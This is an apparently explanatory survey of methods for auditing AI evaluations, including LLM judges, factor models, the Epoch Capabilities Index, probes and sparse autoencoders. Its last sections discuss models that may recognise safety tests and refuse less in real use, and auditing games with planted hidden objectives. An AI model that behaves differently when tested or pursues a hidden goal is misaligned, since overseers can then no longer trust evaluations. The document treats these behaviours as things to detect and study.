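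A high baseline shows only that a scorer could reach a certain level of agreement without measuring the construct, much as researchers lowered FID by matching category counts without improving any image. It does not prove that a judge relies on form. The predictors learned from the labels, which the judge may never have seen, and a predictor trained on one set did much worse on another. In MT-Bench, longer answers may also be better. Controlled edits can test whether a particular judge relies on form.

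Chen and colleagues also claim that the leak becomes visible mainly when the predictor is given both responses in a pair. They base this on comparing a figure corrected for chance with a raw percentage. When both figures are corrected for chance, giving the predictor both responses made the labels easier to predict in two of the four sets and harder in the other two.

An evaluator can run the same test on the 40 known-answer items in the overclaiming specification to see how many can be answered correctly from word count alone.

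### Answers already known to be right or wrong

Checking against known answers also catches the judge with reversed verdicts, which passes every test of S and R. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (August 2026) includes such a check, and its judges' ratings followed the intended order. But the average ratings of right and wrong answers were only 1.59 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 1,500 questions, the four open models that served as judges gave a 4 or a 5 to just 73.3% of the correct answers.

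When the prompt included the correct answer, the gap grew to 3.30 points and the share of correct answers rated 4 or 5 rose to 97.5%. This task is much easier because the judge only has to check whether the answer matches the one in its prompt. The researchers used these easier ratings to set the ends of their scale, but in the main experiment the judges rated answers without seeing the correct one. An evaluator should run known-answer items under the same conditions as the real cases, or the results will overstate how well the judge performs.

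The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the ratings to estimate the quality of each answer. The usual checks showed that the model's estimates were stable. They did not reveal how poorly the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, because they test only the calculation, not the ratings.

The main experiment tested invariance by editing the judge's prompt instead of the answer. Judges rated the same answer twice, once alone and once with what six other participants had said about the question. Mistral 7B tended to raise its rating when the other participants were all correct and lower it when they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse pattern. An audit that edits only the answers would miss this, so the auditor should also vary whatever else the judge sees.

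### Limits of the method

An auditor can call an edit harmless or meaningful only if someone knows the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues' annotators couldn't always agree on the verdict. When an edit added a short explanation of a term, one annotator thought it changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions had no rule for this, so none of the three was clearly wrong. If experts can't label a construct at all, neither S nor R has a definite value.

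Edits test only the differences that somebody thought of. For example, a summary might report that a drug halves a risk without mentioning that the risk fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. None of Chen and colleagues' seven types of meaningful edit covers this omission, so how often a judge catches it would not affect R.

R also depends on the mix of edits. The same seven judges would have had a mean R of 0.445 in an audit that only strengthened quantifiers and 0.210 in one that only removed hedges. Two audits are comparable only if they use the same types of edit in the same proportions. Those proportions should reflect how often each kind of overclaim occurs in real summaries. Chen and colleagues chose their proportions partly by what their generating model could produce and their annotators would accept.

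Their experiment covers one construct, in English, with small changes to single sentences. A judge that misses a deleted "may" might still detect a summary that exaggerates throughout, or it might miss more in a long text than in a sentence. They planned to test whether taking several votes from one judge, or using a panel of judges, raises S without raising R, but have not yet run those tests. The overclaiming specification relies on two additional judges to confirm a ranking, but this evidence does not show that three judges would detect removed hedges better than one.

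That specification doesn't say which rewordings should leave the verdict unchanged, but an evaluator can still use edits to fill the gap. The new entry would list the types of harmless and meaningful edits and the number of each. It would also set a minimum S and a minimum share of correct changes for each type of meaningful edit, so that a judge could not make up for overlooking edits to hedges by catching edits to quantifiers.

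## Auditing an evaluation from patterns of scores

Controlled edits only work if someone knows the correct verdict on each edited item. An auditor can get another kind of evidence from existing scores, without new labels. If evaluators have scored many systems on many tests, the auditor can check which tests rank the systems similarly.

### Tests that should agree and tests that should not

Two tests of the same construct should rank systems similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives an example from mathematics. A model that scores above average on one mathematics benchmark should also do so on another. But if mathematics scores correlated no more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz, they would not be evidence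 of a separate mathematical ability.

The invented table below gives correlations across 50 models. Model size is the logarithm of the number of parameters.

| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B | Reasoning C | History quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning B | 0.50 | | | |
| Reasoning C | 0.45 | 0.80 | | |
| History quiz | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | |
| Model size | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Scores on tests B and C correlate more strongly with each other than with anything else. Test A has the same label, but its scores correlate more strongly with model size and the history quiz than with scores on B or C.

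An auditor can also calculate how much two tests agree among models of equal size. With *s* standing for size, the formula for this partial correlation is

(r_AB − r_As · r_Bs) / √((1 − r_As²)(1 − r_Bs²))

The formula gives (0.50 − 0.85 × 0.50) / √(0.2775 × 0.75), or 0.16, for A and B, and 0.74 for B and C. So A has very little in common with B apart from size.

Larger models may reason better because they are larger, so a test isn't necessarily flawed if its scores rise with model size. If size does improve reasoning, removing its effect also removes part of the construct. B and C could also agree because they use the same judge or the same multiple-choice format, so agreement is better evidence when the tests use different methods.

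Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's method notes give these two figures in the reverse order, probably by mistake.) The scores therefore converge well within a category but barely discriminate between categories. Part of the agreement comes from the choice of models, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. An auditor who wants to separate two constructs should compare models released around the same time.

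### Two models of a score table

A factor model explains the correlations among many tests with a few unobserved quantities called factors. For one system, it is

x = Lf + e

where x lists the system's scores on *p* tests, f lists its values on *k* factors (with *k* smaller than *p*), L is a table of loadings, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. The loading L_ij is how much the score on test *i* rises when factor *j* rises by one unit. If there is only one factor and everything is on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, predict a correlation of 0.72. The fit looks for loadings whose predictions come closest to the observed correlations.

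Item-response models usually deal with single questions. The three-parameter model keeps the ability θ and difficulty β of the Rasch model and adds two parameters, α and c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, for instance 0.2 with five options. When θ equals β, the chance of success is halfway between c and 1. The question's discrimination, α, controls how steeply the chance of success rises with θ around that point.

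With c = 0.2, α = 1 and β = 0, a system with an ability of −2 has a 30% chance of success. The chance rises to 60% at an ability of 0 and 90% at an ability of 2.

### The fit finds a dimension and a person names it

Fitting produces θ and the factors in f as unlabeled columns of numbers, which nobody designed. An analyst names each column after looking at which tests have high loadings on it. A fitted scale is therefore a learned feature, even when people wrote every question and answer key.

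With two or more factors, the scores don't even determine the columns of L. For any invertible matrix R, Lf = (LR)(R⁻¹f), so a different set of factors predicts the same scores. Software uses an additional rule to select one set, such as one that favors loadings that are either large or close to zero.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* openly shows how an analyst chose names for patterns in test scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks that dominated it, so "general capability" was an easy name to choose. The second had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software and negative weights on video and advanced mathematics. The analyst first described it as "good at agentic tasks,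 but bad at vision" and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague then said "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

Both names fit the same numbers, but one describes a skill and the other a developer. Epoch AI compared the component with components from random data and found it only borderline significant.

### Model size and ability in 4,395 models

Kearns's study, a master's thesis made public in February 2026, tests how much fitted dimensions reflect model size. The data cover 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on subjects ranging from sarcasm to logical deduction. The average rank correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores that size alone predicted, so size accounts for only part of the agreement.

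Kearns then compared four factor models, each with five factors. They differ in whether scores rise with the factors along a straight line or an S-shaped curve, and in whether model size is an input. Kearns proposed the version with both the curve and model size, called the structured capabilities model. It treats each ability as *w* · log *n* plus a remainder, where *n* is the number of parameters and *w* is how strongly size affects that ability.

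In the linear version that left out model size, one factor made up 72% of the explained variance, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size, and suspects the same of the "artificial general ability" that Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024. In the structured model, the explained variance was spread more evenly, with 41%, 36% and 14% in the three largest factors.

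However, the curve must have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of model size, because the version with the curve but without size had almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity and slightly worsened the measures of fit alone. Size explained less than half of the differences in the dominant factor. That factor could still be a general ability that larger models tend to have more of.

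In the last test, Kearns left out one set of questions at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 sets. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted set to estimate how scores on it depended on those abilities, and tried to predict the highest 20%.

| Predictor | Average squared error on the highest scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
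| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat model size on all 19 sets, which is good evidence that the fitted abilities capture more than size. It beat principal components on only 12 sets, and the difference between the two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from one set, Temporal sequences.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Fitted scales are already widely used to track AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks. It is based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and some of the company's researchers worked on it. Epoch AI runs the index independently.

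Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. This is the item-response formula without the guessing parameter, applied to whole benchmarks. The fit estimates all three quantities together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch AI sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

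The slope determines how sharply a benchmark's score rises as a model's index rises. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The index thus predicts a model's score on any of the benchmarks, including ones it has not taken. Epoch AI also found that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. This match is some evidence of convergent validity because METR's horizons were not among the index's inputs at the time, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The evidence is limited because both measures rise with release date.

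Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This holds in a specific sense. Each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor, e^α. But the equal spacing depends on the choice of curve. If u = e^C and v = e^D, the formula becomes

expected score = u^α / (u^α + v^α)

The predictions are the same whether we use C or u, but a steady rise in C is an accelerating rise in u. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the scale to look for accelerations in progress, so any acceleration it finds depends on the choice of scale.

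Like other composite scores, the index does not show where a model is strong or weak. If a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark have the same difficulty, slope and noise, a model that scores 70% in mathematics and 40% in coding gets the same capability estimate from them as a model with the reverse scores.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly deals with this by keeping the difficulties and slopes and recalculating each model's capability from the benchmarks in one subject. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies the method to Claude models. The mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These subject scores can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in coding, because the method scales both to rise at the pace of the general index.

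The index also cannot separate broad ability from the effects of training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this training, which would make their models look closer in ability to proprietary models than they are.

### Predicting difficulty from a question's text

Estimating an item's difficulty takes answers from many systems, and a new item has none. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Predictability* describes amortized models, which predict an item's parameters from its text:

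[V̂_j, Ẑ_j] = f(x_j)

P(system *i* succeeds on item *j*) = σ(U_i · V̂_j + Ẑ_j)

Here x_j is the text's embedding, V̂_j is the predicted importance of each ability for the item, Ẑ_j is how easy the item is overall, and U_i lists the system's abilities. An evaluator could use such a model to estimate how hard it would be to summarize a new study without overclaiming, before any system has tried.

The abilities were already learned dimensions that nobody designed, and now the difficulties also depend on learned features, because they depend on whatever the embedding represents. If the older studies about drugs were hard to summarize, the function may predict high difficulty for every new study about drugs, including simple ones. A system that overclaims on a simple one would then lose too little credit.

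An evaluator can check the predictions on items whose difficulty is already known from real answers. Holding back a whole topic is best, because randomly chosen items closely resemble the ones the function learned from.

The same method can predict a system's abilities from its parameter count, architecture and release date. These predictions can fill gaps in a table, but they shouldn't count as measurements, because two systems with the same description would get the same predictions no matter how differently they behaved.

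Stanford AIMS Lab also describes replacing the product U_i · V_j with a neural network. The network can capture more complicated patterns, such as when a system reasons well but fails at multi-step arithmetic. However, the numbers in U_i then no longer have a clear interpretation as abilities.

### Reliability statistics that describe the test material

Some evaluators now calculate reliability statistics for judges. These statistics come from classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus error, X = T + E. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T, so it depends on the material as well as the judge. If the true scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same judge scores summaries that are closer in quality, whose true scores have a variance of only 0.25, reliability is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

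Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines three statistics that can be calculated from one run of a judge, without correct answers. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions by including or leaving out statements from ten-item checklists, so the correct verdict on every item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each statement was present. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and it was wrong on 4.72% of the items. Zhu calculated each statistic from the judge's verdicts and again from the correct verdicts, to find the value a perfect judge would get.

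KR-20 measures whether the checklist items tend to be present in the same answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for a perfect judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy apply when an answer passes if it contains enough of the checklist items. The dependability index compares how far true and observed scores are from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail matches the result that a much larger pool of items would give.

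| Items needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability, judge | Dependability, perfect judge | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

A perfect judge would score 1 if either statistic measured how often the judge's decisions are correct. At most of these pass marks, the real judge even gets a higher Livingston–Lewis figure than the perfect one. That statistic is still useful for estimating whether an answer would pass with a different sample of checklist items.

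Zhu tested one judge on 13 questions with usable output, and there may be more errors among the failed outputs. But the central argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If one judge scores everything under one prompt, the data contain no variation between judges, so no calculation can isolate the judge's contribution.

Zhu recommends comparing each statistic with its value for the correct verdicts and reporting both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. This judge accepted 10.4% of absent statements and rejected 0.1% of those present, so it was far too lenient. An evaluator without correct answers can at least vary the prompt's wording and measure how much the verdicts change. For overclaiming, the evaluator can use the 40 known-answer items to measure how often the judge flags sound summaries and passes exaggerated ones.

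### Dependence on the tests and systems included

The factors fitted to a table of scores depend on which tests and systems it includes. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac found one general factor and one narrower factor in 591 models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise partly because the tests cover too few kinds of ability.

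One reply is to state in advance which tests should load on which factor, so that the data can contradict the theory. Ilić and Gignac did this with a theory of human abilities, and their original structure did not fit the data. Kearns estimated the loadings from the data, so the resulting factors have not yet been tested this way.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that a population of AI models changes too quickly to serve as a reference point. They propose using people instead. A language model rates how much each item demands of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and the levels are then calibrated by the share of the world's population that could answer correctly:

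level = −log_B(share)

With B set to 10, an item that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2. The scale doesn't depend on a population of AI models, so releasing a new model doesn't change it. However, few tests have been given to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues also use a language model to extrapolate from the people who did take them. Their scale adds two learned steps that need their own audits.

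### Related models are not independent samples

The 4,395 models in Kearns's data are not independent, because developers often make a model by training an existing one further, and such related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses. A large family of them can therefore create a correlation on its own. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models, which reduced their sample from 3,862 to 591, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results. Developers may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, which would distort the sample further.

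An auditor can repeat the analysis with one model from each family, or leave out each family in turn. If a factor disappears when the Claude models are left out, it describes that family rather than AI systems in general. These checks reduce the problem but can't remove it, because different developers also use some of the same training data and methods.

### Correlation does not identify a mechanism

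Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A stronger test would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for follow general capability. Outsiders would find this hard to arrange because they don't know what the training data contain.

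A buyer can use the index to predict how a model will do on another ordinary coding benchmark, whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters when the buyer has an unusual task. If scores correlate because of what developers choose to train, a high general score is little evidence about a skill they have ignored. To help distinguish the explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on additional coding problems, leave another copy unchanged, and see whether the first also improves at unrelated tasks.

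## Auditing an evaluation by reading internal features

Scores alone can't show whether systems succeed at two tasks for the same reason. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the reason in its activations, whether the model is the system under evaluation or a learned scorer such as a judge. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models because the developers don't give them access to the activations.

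### Training a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a judge of overclaiming registers hedging. Training a probe takes five steps.

1. Collect summaries that people have labelled as hedged or unhedged.
2. Run the judge on each summary and save its activations, h, from one layer at one position, such as the last token before the verdict.
3. Fit weights v and a constant b so that σ(v · h + b) is close to 1 for hedged summaries and close to 0 for the others.
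4. Test the probe on summaries that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat the process with shuffled labels. If half the summaries are hedged, accuracy should fall to about 50%.

If a probe detects hedging correctly 95% of the time, the activations contain information that predicts hedging. But that information might be about something that accompanies hedging in this sample, such as longer sentences.

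### Training a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what the auditor thought to label, whereas an SAE learns its directions without labels. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a common version. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions.) It encodes an activation x as a list of strengths z, then decodes z into an approximation x̂:

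z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, which has many more directions than x has numbers. W_enc computes a strength for each direction, and TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to 0. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to reduce the loss over a large collection of text.

For example, let x − b be (4, 3), and let the dictionary contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder measures how far x − b extends along each direction, the strengths are 4, 3 and 5. With K = 1, the encoder keeps only the 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), so the loss is 0 and a single direction describes the activation.

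Training doesn't name the directions, so the auditor collects the texts on which a direction is most active and asks a person or a language model what those texts have in common. The answer is a guess from examples, so the auditor should test it on other texts.

The auditor switches off direction *i* by subtracting its contribution, zᵢ times column *i* of W_dec, from the activation. The model then finishes its computation, and the auditor compares the new score with the old one. Any disturbance can change a few verdicts, so the auditor needs to switch off randomly chosen directions for comparison.

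### From a feature to a cause

Suppose the auditor finds a direction that is active on nearly all hedged summaries and few others. The judge rates 80% of summaries as sound when the direction is active and 50% when it isn't. But hedged summaries may also be more faithful to their studies, and the judge could be responding to that faithfulness rather than to the hedging.

The auditor then switches off the hedging direction while the judge re-evaluates 200 summaries it had rated sound. If this changes 60 verdicts, and switching off random directions changes about 4, the hedging direction influences the verdict. If no verdicts change, the judge may still use information about hedging that other directions carry.

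A feature can affect a judge's verdict and still be the wrong basis for it. For example, a judge that gives credit for every "may" will pass some summaries that leave out a 90-day limit stated in the source.

### Rewards as sums of directions

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of the strengths of SAE directions:

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded the later layers, and then trained the weights wᵢ and the earlier layers on preference data. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has 65,536 directions, and at most 192 are active for any response, so a reader can split each reward into at most 192 contributions.

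GPT-4o labeled the directions based on texts that activated them. A direction it associated with harmful advice has a negative weight, and one it associated with ethical considerations has a positive weight. The labels are less certain than the weights. For example, one of the three texts printed as examples of "ethical considerations" is an ordinary offer to answer further questions.

As a test, they changed the weight of the direction most closely associated with safety. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts, while the distribution of all other rewards barely changed. Because the reward is a sum, changing a weight has to change the reward wherever its direction is active, so the test is informative because it shows where the changes occurred. However, the other rewards included those for rejected answers to safety prompts as well as all answers to unrelated prompts, so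 a rise among the rejected safety answers could be hard to see.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 72.5 of the next-best model in the comparison, so tracing rewards to directions need not reduce accuracy. When a randomly initialized layer replaced the SAE's encoder, the score was still 68.4. A reward model can evidently do fairly well without meaningful directions, so accuracy is weak evidence that the labels are right.

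Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on the activations of conventional reward models for safety. They scored each direction by how differently it responded to preferred and rejected answers:

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the direction's total activation on preferred answers and hᵢ⁻ is its total on rejected ones. C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all directions, and it prevents rarely active directions from getting extreme scores. If hᵢ⁺ is 300, hᵢ⁻ is 100 and C is 100, the score is 200/500, or 0.4.

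GPT-4o rated the directions with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating. In a check on 500 random directions, GPT-4o and people gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

The direction with the largest contrast shows why relevance isn't enough. It was more active on preferred answers (a score of +0.59), yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. It may be active on any discussion of harm, including refusals that name the danger.

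Shi and colleagues tested the directions by using them to select training pairs, changing those pairs and training new reward models. The table gives RewardBench scores for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| Reverse 5% of preferences at random | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| Reverse 5% selected by reward difference | 77.70 | 57.54 |
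| Reverse 5% selected by safety directions | 71.76 | 91.34 |
| Remove 4% selected by safety directions | 94.20 | 90.77 |

Reversing the selected preferences damaged safety without harming chat, which is good evidence that the 32 directions can be used to find the pairs from which a model learns about safety. The experiment changed the data instead of switching off the directions, so it doesn't establish that the original model's rewards depended on them.

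### Reading preferences from fifty judges

A judge's activations may predict human preferences better than its verdicts do. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on the activations of 50 open-weight judges to predict which of two answers people had preferred. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the probes matched the human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' verdicts, even after averaging the verdicts over both orders of the answers.

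People preferred the shorter answer 79.9% of the time, so the probes could have learned just to favor short answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before fitting the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels, so the activations contain some information about people's preferences beyond those nine features.

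The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on all eight benchmarks. The first column comes from a predictor that sees only length.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
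| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The probes helped most where length predicted the labels well. The 96% for RewardBench 2 is far above the 62.4% that form-only predictors reached there in the study of controlled edits, so the two studies may have paired the responses differently.

Ranking the judges by their internal readings instead of their verdicts changed the top judge on seven of the eight benchmarks. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.55. A change at the top doesn't mean the new ranking is better. The top judge changed on HH-RLHF, even though the probes were less accurate there than the averaged verdicts. It stayed the same on RewardBench 2, where the probes were much more accurate. On JudgeBench, many judges were nearly tied. The internal ranking is useful only to an evaluator who will use the probe,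 because a judge without one still returns its ordinary verdict.

A probe is a new learned scorer that needs its own validation. The argument that the internal reading is more valid than the verdict rests on its closer agreement with people, but the probe learned from human labels on the same benchmark and the verdict didn't. In a smaller comparison where each method had the same 256 labels, light fine-tuning of the judge reached 72.4%, the probe 63.4% and the unaided verdict 55.0%. The probe did beat one full fine-tuning of a larger judge, though nobody had optimized the fine-tuning settings. A probe trained on LLMBar failed on RewardBench 2, and the best transfer between benchmarks improved on the verdict by only about 3 points.

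Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that score one answer at a time against a rubric, as the overclaiming judge does, and found no advantage in reading the activations. They had predicted this because there is no difference in length or position to exploit when only one answer is scored. But the result is hard to interpret because the judges' ordinary scores also had almost no correlation with people's scores, so there may have been nothing for the probes to recover.

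In 41 of the judges, the researchers also changed activations during a run. Switching off the components most tied to position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random components. Removing a length direction eliminated length bias but left agreement with people unchanged. These experiments show that some internal features cause verdicts, but not that the judges used the preference information the probes recovered. Mukherjee and Sitaram make this distinction too.

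They also compared the removal experiments with direct logit attribution, which takes less compute and estimates each component's contribution to the output without removing it. The two methods' rankings of components had a correlation of only 0.31. An auditor who wants to claim that a feature caused a score should therefore test the claim by switching the feature off.

### Which abilities a benchmark draws on

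The same methods can test whether a benchmark measures what it is named after, by examining the internals of a model that takes it. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of a model associated with ten abilities and measured how much its benchmark scores fell. They had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability, then estimated how much each parameter θⱼ mattered to those questions from the size of (∂L/∂θⱼ) · θⱼ, where L is the model's loss. This approximates how much the loss would change if the parameter were zero. They then set the top 1.024% of parameters in the feed-forward layers to zero and ran the benchmarks again.

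The Ability Impact Score expresses the fall as a share of the model's lead over guessing:

impact = (original score − score after removal) / (original score − chance score)

If a model scores 80% on questions with four options and 58% after the removal, the impact is 22/55, or 0.4.

Llama 3.1 8B's performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, depended most on the parameters associated with recalling knowledge and understanding relations between things in a text. The parameters associated with quantitative reasoning had only a moderate effect. Its performance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depended mainly on the parameters associated with analogical and inductive reasoning and very little on those associated with recalling knowledge.

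This is causal evidence about parameters, but the names of the abilities still come from the diagnostic questions. Parameters that matter for knowledge questions may also help the model read any long question, and removing them would then lower its GSM8K score even if the problems required no stored facts. The results also describe how particular models solve a benchmark, and another model might solve it differently.

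Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used SAE directions to measure what benchmarks cover. They calculated a direction's coverage by dividing its total activation on a benchmark by the average total for all directions. Across ten benchmarks, 314 directions in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, about 1% of the total, had almost no coverage. These included directions labelled as legal concepts and as the AI's own instructions and role. Some of the best-covered directions concerned English football.

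The estimate of a model's performance on a concept is the average of its results, with each item weighted by the concept's activation. If a concept has an activation of 3 on an item the model gets right and 1 on an item it gets wrong, performance on the concept is 3/4, or 75%. This average shows only a correlation, so a concept will seem difficult for the model if it appears mostly in questions that are hard for other reasons.

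A mathematics benchmark can ignore legal concepts, so low coverage isn't necessarily a fault either. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama dictionary's concepts to be relevant, depending on the benchmark. The number of gaps also depends on the dictionary, because larger SAEs may learn narrower, composed concepts, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports.

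### When a model recognizes a test

A safety evaluation may unintentionally measure a model's ability to recognize a test. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 98 of 100 test scenarios, but in only 85 after the auditor switches off a direction associated with recognizing tests. If switching off random directions leaves refusals near 98, the original score partly depended on recognition, and the model may refuse less often in real use.

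*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's reports on two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use internal readings to look for signs that a model has recognized an evaluation without mentioning it. Nobody has a correct answer to compare these readings with, and most of the reports' examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

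### Auditing games and natural behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to discover it. The researchers know what the behaviour is, so they can check the investigators' answers. A tool is useful if investigators who have it do better than those who don't. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model for such a game, and other researchers have planted secret knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues, including Marks, report that tools that read activations helped investigators in these games.

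But planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Narrow training can leave a concept active even when nothing in the prompt relates to it. In one game, the model had to keep a word secret, and investigators could find it by looking for active concepts that were absent from the conversation. Similar strategies worked on the models from Marks and colleagues' game. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

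Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, they gave Gemma 3 27B a program with a function whose parameters were named `max` and `min`. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When they renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

They turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The true claims came from edits that moved the rate by at least 50 points, and the false ones from edits that moved it by at most 15. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools: an SAE with labelled directions, a network that describes activations in words,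 or a model that answers questions about activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. The AUC measures how well the estimates rank true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results were similar for a second target model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The tools' output often included both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. Among claims whose edits did change the behaviour, the causal relation was explicit in the verbal descriptions of activations only 0.6% of the time. This is strong evidence against treating a list of active directions as an explanation, but not against switching directions off, because the rules allowed the predictor only to read activations. Changing them would have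 come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

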